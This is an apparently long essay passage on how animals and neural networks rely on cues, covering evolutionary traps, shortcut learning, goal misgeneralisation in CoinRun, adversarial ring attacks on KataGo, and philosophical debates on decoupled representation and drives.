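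Other nest beetles exploit the way ants care for their young. *Behavior and exocrine glands in the myrmecophilous beetle Lomechusoides strumosus* (Hölldobler, Kwapich and Haight, 2018) describes how ants lick a newly arrived beetle's secretions, become less aggressive, pick it up by tufts of hair and carry it to the chambers where they raise their larvae. There the beetle eats the larvae, and the ants feed it. To measure the feeding, the researchers gave ants radioactively labelled honey water. After a day with ants from a nest where they had already lived, the beetles contained about as much labelled food as the ants did. Beetles housed with unfamiliar ants contained only about 10% as much as those ants.

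Hölldobler and colleagues conclude that the beetles have "broken the ants' communication code", most likely by imitating the chemical signal that prompts ants to tend their brood. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar ants suggests that something else matters too. The researchers think the beetles also pick up the colony's odour during close contact with the ants.

A mimic can also copy a cue that attracts many species. In *The floral illusion*, Alam, Kessler and colleagues (2026) found that larvae of the parasitic blister beetle *Meloe proscarabaeus* attract bees by producing several floral scents. These compounds are common among flowers and known to attract many kinds of bee, so the larvae do not have to match one particular flower.

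### Beetles and beer bottles

A cue can fail without anyone copying it. In 1981 the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz were looking for insects near Dongara in Western Australia when they found male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. They put four bottles on open ground to see whether this would happen again. According to their 1983 report, as quoted in KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes, and a total of six males mounted the bottles and stayed until the biologists removed them.

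Males of this species fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females, which are golden brown and covered with small dimples. The bottles were also golden brown, with small bumps near the base that reflected light in a similar way. Crew adds in *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* that males ignored bottles of other shades. Some males fell off the golden brown bottles with heat exhaustion, and ants attacked one that was still trying to mate. A dead male covered with ants lay nearby.

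Biologists call this an evolutionary trap. A response that evolved in one environment misleads animals when something new produces the same cue. KUNC gives another example from the American Midwest, where hummingbirds mistook red insulators on electric fences for flowers and died when they touched the wires. Neither the brewers nor the makers of the insulators gained anything by misleading animals.

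The bottle test was small and did not separate colour from size or texture. Colour clearly mattered, but the males may have needed all three. If so, they were not relying on a single cue in the strict sense, and using several did not protect them because the bottles matched on every one.

### Whether pure detection systems exist

Spurrett warns that it is unclear whether any animal has a detection system in the strict sense. At least some of Sterelny's examples are more flexible than his definition allows, in what they detect or in how they respond. For example, male fireflies in Mexico that answered a predator's signal did not all fly straight to her.

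Ants also seem to use more than one cue to judge their guests. *Multiple phenotypic traits as triggers of host attacks towards ant symbionts* found that attacks depend on a guest's body size and overall shape, as well as how accurately it mimics the ants' scent. *Ant responses in a lycaenid–ant symbiosis* found that surface chemicals alone do not explain how ants respond to a butterfly that lives in partnership with them.

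A more basic objection is that much simple behaviour does not consist of separate cues and responses. Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny against Akins and Pollon, who argued that detection systems cannot explain a great deal of the most basic behaviour. He denies that Sterelny's account needs major revision, but accepts that control often involves continuous coordination and that the line between input and output can blur. An animal that turns as it runs, for example, changes what it senses with every step.

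Spurrett nevertheless considers the detection system a useful idealisation. It gives a simple starting point for working out what an animal would gain or lose by using more cues or having more responses. It is also useful for thinking about neural networks, which can come to depend on one feature of their input even when many others are available.

### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped together many failures that researchers had treated as separate. A network has learned a shortcut when it uses a rule that works on its training data and on new data of the same kind, but fails when conditions change.

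Their simplest demonstration used a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When stars and moons could appear in any of these places, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify the objects by their position rather than their appearance.

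At least three rules would have worked in training, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. These rules fit the training data equally well, so the network learned the one that was easiest for it. Each position in the picture had its own weights in this network, which made location easy to use. A convolutional network applies the same weights across the whole picture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that using one would have prevented this particular shortcut.

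The way networks are trained also helps explain why one may stop at the easiest rule. Networks that classify pictures commonly train with the same penalty as language models, −log p, where p is now the probability the network gives to the correct category. A network that cannot tell stars from moons gives each a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of 0.69. If it learns to use location and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, the penalty falls to 0.01. Learning about shape could then lower the penalty by at most another 0.01, so training does little to encourage it.

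Animals show a related effect called blocking. Once an animal has learned that a flash of light predicts food, it sometimes fails to learn that a new cue predicts the food equally well.

The same pattern appeared in practical systems. One network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others. The early language model BERT relied on superficial cues, such as the word "not", to pick out the correct line of argument in a test of reasoning. Its score fell to chance when researchers removed these cues.

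Geirhos and colleagues doubted that larger datasets would solve the problem on their own. Many shortcuts come from real regularities, such as cows usually standing on grass. A million photographs may show many breeds of cow, in all kinds of light, and still have grass in nearly all of them. A network that identifies cows by the grass will then do well on most of these photographs but fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

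A test with the same regularities as the training data cannot reveal a shortcut, and experiments on animals have the same limitation. Geirhos and colleagues recount an anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they could no longer tell the colours apart once the researchers controlled for smell.

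### The coin at the end of the level

In the examples so far, the network only had to name what was in its input. A network that acts in an environment can also learn a shortcut, and may skilfully pursue the wrong goal. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. A program generates the levels. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. It dies if it touches an obstacle, and only the coin earns reward.

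Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After training, the agents reliably avoided the obstacles and reached the coin. The researchers then tested them on levels with the coin at a random place they could reach. The agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

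Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. The CoinRun agents could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but they used these skills to reach the wrong place.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so its score alone can be misleading. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent, which did not seek out the coin, may have scored slightly higher because of its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

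Langosco and colleagues then found that randomising the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and that doing so in more levels reduced it further. At 2%, ignoring the coin would have lost agents the reward in fewer than 1% of all training levels, if such agents still get a randomly placed coin about 55% of the time, as the baseline in the follow-up did. Those few losses were apparently enough for training to favour agents that went to the coin.

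*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from spreading the coins over a wider area during training. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

The variety in the original 100,000 levels helped the agents learn to handle unfamiliar obstacles. But they could not learn from it to prefer the coin to the end of the level, because the coin was always at the end. Langosco and colleagues conclude that preventing the failure took diversity "of a different sort". Desmond's advice to specify the pattern of variation therefore applies to training environments as well as natural ones.

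### What the agents had learned

The agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than following the rule "go to the right". To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times that the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

The agent's network consists of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. These estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall, and it made no discernible difference whether a coin was visible. The critic had therefore learned to associate the wall with reward, while the actor had learned to move right. Neither rule depended on the coin, though both had worked in training.

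The researchers found similar failures in three other tasks. The table shows what the agents did when the conditions changed.

| Task | What earned reward in training | What changed in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin at the right-hand end | The coin was in a random place | Went to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching cheese in the upper right corner | The cheese was in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
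| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow line | It had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | There were twice as many keys as chests | Often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

The yellow gem is a less clear case of failure than the coin. Nothing in training showed which mattered, colour or shape, and a person might also have chosen the gem. Whether the agent was wrong depends on what its developers wanted.

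None of these agents closely resembles a detection system. A cockroach's response to air involves a narrow range of cues and actions, whereas the CoinRun agent adjusts its movements to each new arrangement of obstacles. Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to measure this difference. They compared the explanation that an agent took a path in pursuit of some goal with the explanation that it was following fixed rules for reacting to what was in front of it, as a detection system does.

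They tried this measure on simulated paths through a grid. When a path led efficiently to where the goal used to be, the measure gave a probability of 0.9999 that it came from a goal-directed agent. When the path came from a system that moved at random until it found a memorised route, the probability was about 0.07. The researchers constructed these paths themselves and acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments. Still, the results show that a system can have considerable agency while pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend.

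### How far the comparison goes

The jewel beetles and the CoinRun agents failed for much the same reason. Before there were beer bottles, a male beetle that approached anything large, golden brown and dimpled would presumably have found a female. In the original CoinRun training, an agent that went to the right-hand end of the level always found the coin. The cue and the target always occurred together during selection or training, so following the cue worked as well as following the target.

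The comparison with mimicry is less exact. A mimic probably begins by exploiting a cue that used to be reliable, but once mimics are common, their victims regularly encounter the cue without the target. Male fireflies that are deceived may die before they mate, so selection continues to favour males that are harder to catch. It also favours predators that are better at catching them. But a fixed training set does not change in response to what a network has learned, and training cannot correct a shortcut that no example penalises.

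People can act as the opponent that a neural network otherwise lacks. Geirhos and colleagues discuss adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes, sometimes invisible to people, that cause a network to give the wrong answer. Someone who searches for such changes exploits the features the network relies on, much as a mimic exploits an animal's cues. But a network with fixed weights will keep making the same mistake until its developers retrain it.

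Animals and networks also differ in why they come to rely on simple cues. An animal with a detection system doesn't have to build and run something more elaborate. A standard network usually does the same amount of computation whether it has learned to use location or shape. It relies on a shortcut such as location because it learned the shortcut first or more easily.

Separating the cue from the target does not always remove reliance on the cue. Male fireflies still respond to flashes because most alternatives are worse. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner of the maze and gradually enlarged that region. The agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until it was quite large. In the task with keys and chests, collecting keys was never a perfect substitute for opening chests, but the agents learned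 to pursue keys because doing so earned plenty of reward while keys were scarce.

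## Combining cues when the world misleads

Cuckoos lay eggs in reed warblers' nests, and the eggs can closely resemble the warblers' own. A warbler that judged eggs by one feature would be as easy to exploit as an ant that judges intruders by scent alone. But the warbler also uses evidence beyond the egg itself. For example, according to *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018), it is more likely to reject an egg if it has not yet laid any that season, or if it has recently seen a cuckoo nearby.

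### Three kinds of informational environment

Reed warblers need more than one cue because they do not live in a transparent environment, where a single cue would be enough. *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* (Autzen 2017) describes a translucent environment as one where things that matter in the same way can look or smell different, and things that matter in different ways can seem alike. Artificial sweeteners are an example of the second problem, because they activate taste receptors whose function is to respond to digestible sugar but provide no nutrition. Sweeteners do not benefit from this mistake, but cuckoos and camouflaged predators benefit from the mistakes they cause, which makes an environment hostile as well as translucent.

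### How combining cues helps

A warbler that uses robust tracking relies on several cues to tell whether an egg is a cuckoo's. Sterelny lists the egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how cues that are inconclusive alone can make a strong case together. Suppose that one egg in 20 is a cuckoo's, so the odds are 1 to 19. If an unusual colour is four times as common among cuckoo eggs as among warbler eggs, seeing it raises the odds to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. A recent cuckoo sighting, if it is also four times as likely when the egg is a cuckoo's, raises the odds to 16 to 19, or 46%. An unusual size that is also four times as common among cuckoo eggs raises them to 64 to 19, or 77%.

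If cuckoos evolve eggs of exactly the right colour, the warbler loses one of these cues but keeps the other two. However, the multiplication is valid only if the cues fail independently. The colour and texture of female jewel beetles failed together as cues because beer bottles shared both.

Robust tracking, which combines several cues, can be useful even when no opponent is trying to mislead the animal. Spurrett points out that people have about eight cold receptors for each warm one on the nose and four for each warm one on the cheeks, but almost no cold receptors on the lips. No single patch of skin shows whether the body needs warmth, so the nervous system has to combine signals from different patches.

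However many cues the warbler combines, they all feed into one decision, whether to reject the egg. Spurrett describes robust tracking as an elaboration on the input side. Response breadth, the ability to respond in several ways to the same registered state, requires a separate change on the output side. Autzen groups robust tracking with detection systems because both tie what the animal registers to a specific response.

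### Sterelny's conjecture about errors

Sterelny thought that the number of behaviours a tracking state guides affects which errors selection eliminates. If the state controls only escape, selection can favour a mechanism that makes more errors, as long as they do little harm, as with needless escapes. If the state can guide many kinds of behaviour, he conjectured, there is no longer a reason to avoid one kind of error by making more of the other, and selection favours reliability.

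Autzen tested both halves with a model of an animal that either flees or stays. Fleeing from a predator earns 1, and so does staying when there is none. Fleeing needlessly earns 0.5, and staying when a predator is present earns 0.1. Missing a predator therefore loses 0.9 compared with the correct choice, and a false alarm loses 0.5.

Mechanism 1 raises a false alarm on 5% of safe occasions and misses 10% of predators. Mechanism 2 has these rates reversed. When a predator is present, mechanism 1 earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 on average, and when none is present it earns 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. The same sums for mechanism 2 give 0.955 and 0.95. If predators are present with probability p, the expected payoffs are

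- mechanism 1: 0.91p + 0.975(1 − p)
- mechanism 2: 0.955p + 0.95(1 − p)

| How often a predator is present | Mechanism 1 (more misses) | Mechanism 2 (more false alarms) | Selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.943 | 0.953 | Mechanism 2 |
| 1% of the time | 0.974 | 0.950 | Mechanism 1 |

False alarms do less harm than misses in both rows, but the mechanism that raises more false alarms does better than mechanism 1 only if predators are present more than about 36% of the time. Compared with mechanism 1, it gains 0.045 when a predator is present and loses 0.025 when none is.

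Autzen concludes that the first half of the conjecture, taken as a general rule, commits the base-rate fallacy, which is ignoring how common something is when drawing a conclusion that depends on it. The rule compares the harm done by each kind of error but leaves out how often the animal could make each one. The signal-detection condition of Turner and colleagues avoids this problem because it multiplies each loss by the probability of the state in which it occurs.

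The criticism depends on reading Sterelny's claim as a general rule. He wrote that selection "can" favour the mechanism whose errors do less harm, and the first row of the table shows a case where it does. Autzen accepts that the general rule holds if all states of the environment are equally probable.

The same arithmetic gives the proportion of alarms that are correct. If an animal with the error rates of mechanism 1 faces 10,000 occasions, with a predator present on 100 of them, it flees from 90 of the predators but also flees on 495 of the 9,900 safe occasions. Fewer than one in six of its escapes is from a real predator. If predators were present half the time, about 95% of its escapes would be from real predators. Autzen used this calculation to assess the philosopher Marc Artiga's suggestion that most cockroach escapes are probably false alarms. With these error rates, most escapes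 are false alarms only if predators are present less than about 5% of the time.

### When selection favours reliability

Autzen tested the second half of the conjecture by letting the animal's behaviour depend on background information as well as on whether it had registered a predator. An animal that registers a predator will probably take evasive action, but may instead stay put and gather more information.

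Let a be the probability that the animal takes evasive action after registering a predator, and b the probability that it does so after registering none. With the payoffs above, reducing the miss rate by an amount m raises the expected payoff by

p × m × (a − b) × 0.9

This is positive whenever a is greater than b, so selection favours the mechanism that misses fewer predators. Autzen upholds the second half of the conjecture on this basis, but with conditions. What the animal registers must make the appropriate behaviour more likely. If a equals b, accuracy makes no difference to what the animal does, so selection does not act on it. Animals must also encounter predators independently and have independent background information. If the whole population shares both, the result depends on the numbers.

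The last condition concerns the meaning of "reliable". Autzen counts one mechanism as more reliable than another if it has a lower rate of one type of error and no higher rate of the other. This definition cannot rank mechanisms 1 and 2. A definition that put misses first could rank them, but it would make the conjecture false, because it would rate a mechanism with 5% misses and 50% false alarms above one with 6% misses and 5% false alarms, although the second yields more in Autzen's example (0.81 against 0.75).

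The formula also counts against Sterelny's contrast. As Autzen notes, selection for reliability becomes weaker when the link is loosened. In a tightly linked system, a is 1 and b is 0, so a − b is as large as it can be. If predators are present half the time, halving a 10% miss rate is then worth 0.0225. With the same predators but a at 0.8 and b at 0.2, it is worth only 0.0135.

The preference for less harmful errors also remains in this model. Loosening the link reduces the harm from misses and from false alarms by the same factor, so mechanism 2 still beats mechanism 1 whenever predators are present more than 36% of the time. This may be because Autzen simplifies by giving all evasive actions the same payoff. Sterelny had in mind a state with many uses, where a false alarm does little harm if the animal merely looks up but could be disastrous if it abandons its young. The model leaves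 out such differences, so it doesn't test that part of the conjecture.

### An opponent that looks for mistakes

In Autzen's model, p is fixed. But in a hostile environment, an opponent that benefits from a particular mistake can make the situation that causes that mistake more common. Programs that play the board game Go show how much this affects a trained system.

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group by surrounding it. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by self-play: it played against itself and trained on the results. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses these to search through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits per move. Self-play seems a good way to remove weaknesses, because any weakness the program finds in its opponent is also its own.

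Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversaries could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. One adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early and losing on points when KataGo played without search. The researchers blocked this trick with a rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a new adversary against the repaired program.

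The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

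The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. But a Go expert on the team learned the adversary's method from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Adam Gleave, another member of the team, told Scientific American that he had wrestled with whether such programs should still count as superhuman.

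KataGo's network takes in the whole board, so its mistake does not come from having only a single cue, as a detection system's might. Autzen's arithmetic suggests one reason why training did not correct it. If large rings seldom arise in self-play, misjudging them rarely affects the result, just as mechanism 1 loses little by missing predators where predators are rare. The adversary, however, creates these positions regularly.

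### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. This was enough to defeat the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

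Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the first of the other two, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

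| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games started from ring positions (December 2023 network) | Inducing KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with more training (May 2024 network) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
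| The same | A long ring with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But attackers often needed far less computing than the defenders had used, and this one needed less than 5% as much. People find the variants of the ring about equally easy to handle, but KataGo did not reliably apply what it learned about one to the next.

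Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. When an opponent chooses moves exactly as the program does, the program may seldom explore unfamiliar positions. They suggest training against a population of different strategies, or finding ways to generate attacks with less computing, since the attacks in their nine rounds took 18 times as much as the defences. Their experiments do not show that either would work.

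### Later work

A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has done better against the original attack. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that this design cut the adversary's success from 70.44% to 23.91% in 24 games that Wang and colleagues had provided. But both networks learned from human games. Ju and colleagues also used the existing adversary, and KataGo's developers had already shown that stopping a fixed attack is the easier task.

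KataGo adopted a transformer design in 2026. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by a company that sells Go analysis, reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights" but gives no results against ring attacks. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with KataGo's creator, still includes circular groups among the positions that Go programs handle badly.

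*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method for finding a program's weaknesses with less computation. It searches for varied situations in which the program plays badly. It doesn't have to train an adversary for each program, which took a lot of computation in the nine rounds of attack and defence.

Weaknesses of this kind also occur in cooperative games, where they are harder to study because an adversary can ruin the score by sabotaging the shared task. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) introduced a training method that prevents such sabotage. In the cooking game Overcooked, a program trained by self-play earned 240 points with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a partner found by the new method. In a separate test, programs trained against such partners scored well even when new partners tried to expose their weaknesses,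 while standard adversarial training failed because the agents sabotaged themselves.

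## Information that is not tied to one response

A reed warbler's cues all serve one decision, but a vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or become more watchful, depending on the circumstances. Sterelny uses this example to illustrate response breadth.

Spurrett explains that Sterelny's decoupled representations combine response breadth with robust tracking. Sterelny considers them belief-like because they are not tied to one behaviour. For example, a person who believes that it is raining may take an umbrella, close a window or cancel a picnic. *Decoupled Representation* (2005), a blog post about Sterelny's book, quotes his description of true beliefs as a "fuel for success", a store of information that helps an animal in many different actions.

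Simpler animals often lack this separation between information and action. In *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, Papineau (2004) gives the example of a frog catching flies. The visual states that make it turn its head and snap its tongue never lead to other behaviour. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls such states "pushmi-pullyu" representations, because they describe a situation and direct a response at the same time.

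A state can carry useful information even if it is tied to one response. Ganson, in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, considers predators born with an aversion to brightly coloured poisonous frogs. If harmless mimics became more common, the predators would still avoid every bright frog, but they would miss more safe meals. Ganson argues that the information in the predators' visual states therefore helps explain how well the response works, even though the response never varies.

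Sterelny describes decoupled representation as "nothing but very broad-banded response". *Decoupled Representation* questions this. An animal might have many responses but choose each one using a separate, immediate cue, without any decoupled state. Another animal might use a decoupled state in long-term memory to choose between only two actions. The number of responses an animal can make is therefore an uncertain guide to whether its inner states are decoupled.

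### One eagle or three

The vervet monkey itself may not have a decoupled representation. It could have three inner states, one for a distant eagle, one for an eagle at middle distance and one for an eagle about to strike, each producing only one response. Sterelny acknowledged this possibility in a footnote, crediting Matteo Mameli and Godfrey-Smith. He answered that the monkey's general representation of an eagle would still not be tied to one response. Papineau thinks this answer is fair, but he would prefer a definition on which decoupling doesn't disappear when we describe the animal's states more finely.

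It is similarly unclear when two behaviours count as different. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, notes that someone could count a heart beating 80 times a minute as doing something different from one beating 90 times. Almost any state that affects behaviour would then be tied to several responses. Ward suggests that the purpose of an explanation might determine which differences count, or that two behaviours might count as different only if the system using the representation treats them differently. She concedes that the first solution makes representation relative to what researchers want to explain, and that the second may be circular.

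Papineau instead proposes that a representation is decoupled if it leads to different behaviour when the animal wants different things. For example, an animal that sees a fruit tree may lie in its shade when hot and climb the tree when hungry. Papineau defines a motivational state as one whose function is to produce a particular effect, such as getting food or warmth. A belief-like state provides information that serves whichever motivation is active, and has no such effect of its own.

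This test avoids the problem with the eagle. Even if we divide the animal's representation of the tree into "tree nearby" and "tree far away", each could still guide both shade-seeking and climbing. The animal's behaviour changes because its needs change, even if it registers exactly the same thing.

An animal that uses a tree for both shade and food does not necessarily pass the test, because it may be responding to a shadow in one case and to fruit in the other. Frogs seem to work like this. They use different visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and jump away from looming threats, and damage to the visual system can disrupt one of these abilities while sparing others.

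### What a rat learns about a lever

Suppose a hungry rat hears a bell, presses a lever and gets food. In stimulus–response learning, the rat learns to associate the bell with pressing, but does not learn what pressing achieves, so it will press whenever the bell rings, even if it is full. In response–outcome learning, it also learns that pressing produces food, so it presses only when it wants food.

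Papineau imagines a rat that has learned to press a lever when it hears a bell and is hungry, and to pull a chain when it hears the same bell and is thirsty. The rat's representation of the bell counts as decoupled under his test. Stimulus–response learning alone could not produce this behaviour, because the responses it produces do not depend on what the animal wants. Such learning could still produce response breadth, since an animal might learn one response to a distant fruit tree and another to a nearby one.

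To find out which kind of learning controls a response, researchers make the reward less attractive. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment in which Adams trained animals on a simple task, such as pressing a lever for a reward. The animals then received the reward together with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When they returned to the task, they got no reward, so they could not learn during the test that the response now produced something unpleasant. Animals without much extra training responded less than before. They had apparently learned what the response produced and no longer wanted it.

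*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version with two responses. An animal learns to press a lever for one reward, such as food pellets, and pull a chain for another, such as a sugar solution. It then eats or drinks its fill of one reward. If it has learned which response produces which reward, it should now favour the response that produces the other one. A general loss of energy or appetite would not explain this preference, since it would reduce both responses.

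Mice show the same sensitivity. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers let mice drink a liquid food for 45 minutes before testing them at a lever. On one day the food had the flavour the mice had earned by pressing during training, and on another day it had a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the earned flavour, although they had drunk similar amounts of both.

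With enough repetition, an action can become a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* explains that animals perform habits more automatically, without representing the goal in memory. The same rat may therefore use a signal flexibly at first and rigidly later. In work on human behaviour, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed actions can be mistaken for habits if the experiment has not reduced the value of the outcome enough.

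These experiments mostly show that animals reduce a response when they no longer want its outcome. The rat in Papineau's example also uses one signal to guide two different responses. *Stimulus control of habits* reports that rats followed a signal indicating which of two responses would produce a reward, and that the signalled response was sensitive to the reward's value. This suggests that the signal selected a link between a response and its outcome, rather than triggering the response through a direct association.

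A rat's knowledge of what a lever does may be less flexible than its knowledge that a bell is ringing. In experiments by the psychologist Tony Dickinson, rats stopped pressing a lever if food arrived just as often when they did not press it. But they kept pressing if a brief flash came before the food that arrived without a press. They seemed to treat the flash as the cause of that food and the lever as the cause of the rest.

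Sterelny points out that the rats used this causal knowledge only to press levers. Papineau agrees, and suggests this may be because the knowledge is just a tendency to press the lever in similar situations when hungry, which could not guide any other behaviour. A rat might therefore have a decoupled representation of the bell without having decoupled knowledge of what the lever does.

### How common is decoupling?

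Sterelny conjectured that true decoupled representations might have appeared only when great apes began to track one another's mental states. Papineau expects them to be much more widespread, because any animal capable of response–outcome learning could have them. He also thinks Sterelny's account implies that rats have them. Sterelny explains some of Dickinson's results by supposing that the rats' learned responses depend on their drives, and this is the kind of sensitivity to motivation that Papineau's test requires.

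Christensen (2010), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, argues that decoupled representation, properly understood, is ubiquitous among multicellular animals. He also argues that Sterelny's definition does not capture belief-like representation. If he is right on both points, decoupling did not evolve late and does not adequately explain what distinguishes beliefs from simpler states.

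A loose definition of decoupling could include very simple animals, such as a sea slug that Spurrett describes. The slug eats almost anything and would eat its own eggs, but it releases a hormone during egg-laying that inhibits eating. Its response to food therefore depends on its internal condition. If this were enough for decoupling, decoupled states would be common, and many would have little resemblance to beliefs. Papineau's examples set a higher standard, because the animal uses the same representation to pursue different ends, whereas the slug's hormone only switches off one behaviour.

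Walmsley also defends Sterelny against Christensen, but he accepts that Sterelny gives few details of the continuity between simple and complex control, and he expands this part of the theory. If decoupling comes in degrees, finding a little of it in simple animals is less of a problem for Sterelny. This does not answer Christensen's other objection, because a state could gain uses without becoming more like a belief.

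### Drives and preferences

An animal that can respond to a tree in several ways still has to choose one of them. Sterelny denies that the pressures that favour belief-like states also favour desire-like states. Cuckoos benefit from misleading warblers, but the parts of an animal's body all benefit from its survival and reproduction. He therefore expects selection to make internal signals honest and clear.

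Sterelny thinks most animals can rely on drives, which signal that the body has departed from its normal state. For instance, a lack of water produces thirst, which makes the animal drink. If two drives conflict, a built-in ranking can settle which one the animal acts on. Sterelny contrasts drives with preferences, which he defines as motivation based on representations of the external world. He asks what an animal would gain from having preferences about drinks if it could simply feel thirsty.

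He accepts that hominids, and perhaps a few other animals, have preferences as well as drives. Preferences can help an animal choose among many possible behaviours or deal with needs that its ancestors never had. But he believes even humans have only partly made the transition from drives to preferences. He doubts that the preferences people attribute to one another even roughly match the inner states that control their actions.

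Papineau questions whether drives and preferences differ in kind. The table lists four advantages that Sterelny attributes to preferences, alongside Papineau's reasons for doubt.

| Advantage attributed to preferences | Papineau's doubt |
|---|---|
| They free motivation from immediate feelings of reward | Patients who had lost emotional reactions struggled to make everyday choices, so higher desires may also depend on feelings |
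| They can aim at changes in the external world | The male sex drive already aims at such a change, fertilisation |
| Animals can learn new ones | Many birds and mammals can learn to value something that regularly precedes a reward, such as a landmark on the way to food |
| They allow several wants to influence behaviour together | Any animal might eat and watch for predators at the same time, because these activities do not conflict |

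Papineau concludes that humans can learn to want more things than other animals because they can represent more things, and that this difference is one of degree.

Spurrett challenges Sterelny's claim that internal signals are clear. The response of salt receptors, for example, depends partly on how much sodium is already in the body, so their signals can be ambiguous. Signals from different organs also travel at different speeds. In his later paper, Spurrett adds that the genes in one individual do not always benefit from the same outcomes, and that most large animals host other organisms, which may benefit from manipulating the animals' signals.

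An animal with perfect information about its needs would still not always know what to do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. A dehydrated one can drink or eat, because almost all food contains water. These options differ in the energy and time they take and in how dangerous they are. Spurrett compares the problem to chess, where players can see the whole position and still find it hard to choose a move.

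An animal that ranks its drives in a fixed order can decide quickly but may miss better options. Suppose one site offers 10 units of water and no food, while another offers 9 units of water and 8 of food. An animal that always puts thirst before hunger will choose the first site, giving up 8 units of food for one extra unit of water. If an animal instead values a unit of water w times as much as a unit of food, the first site is worth 10w and the second 9w + 8, so it should choose the second unless w is greater than 8. If the animal is dangerously dehydrated, w may well be that high. Representing values lets an animal change its choice as its needs change.

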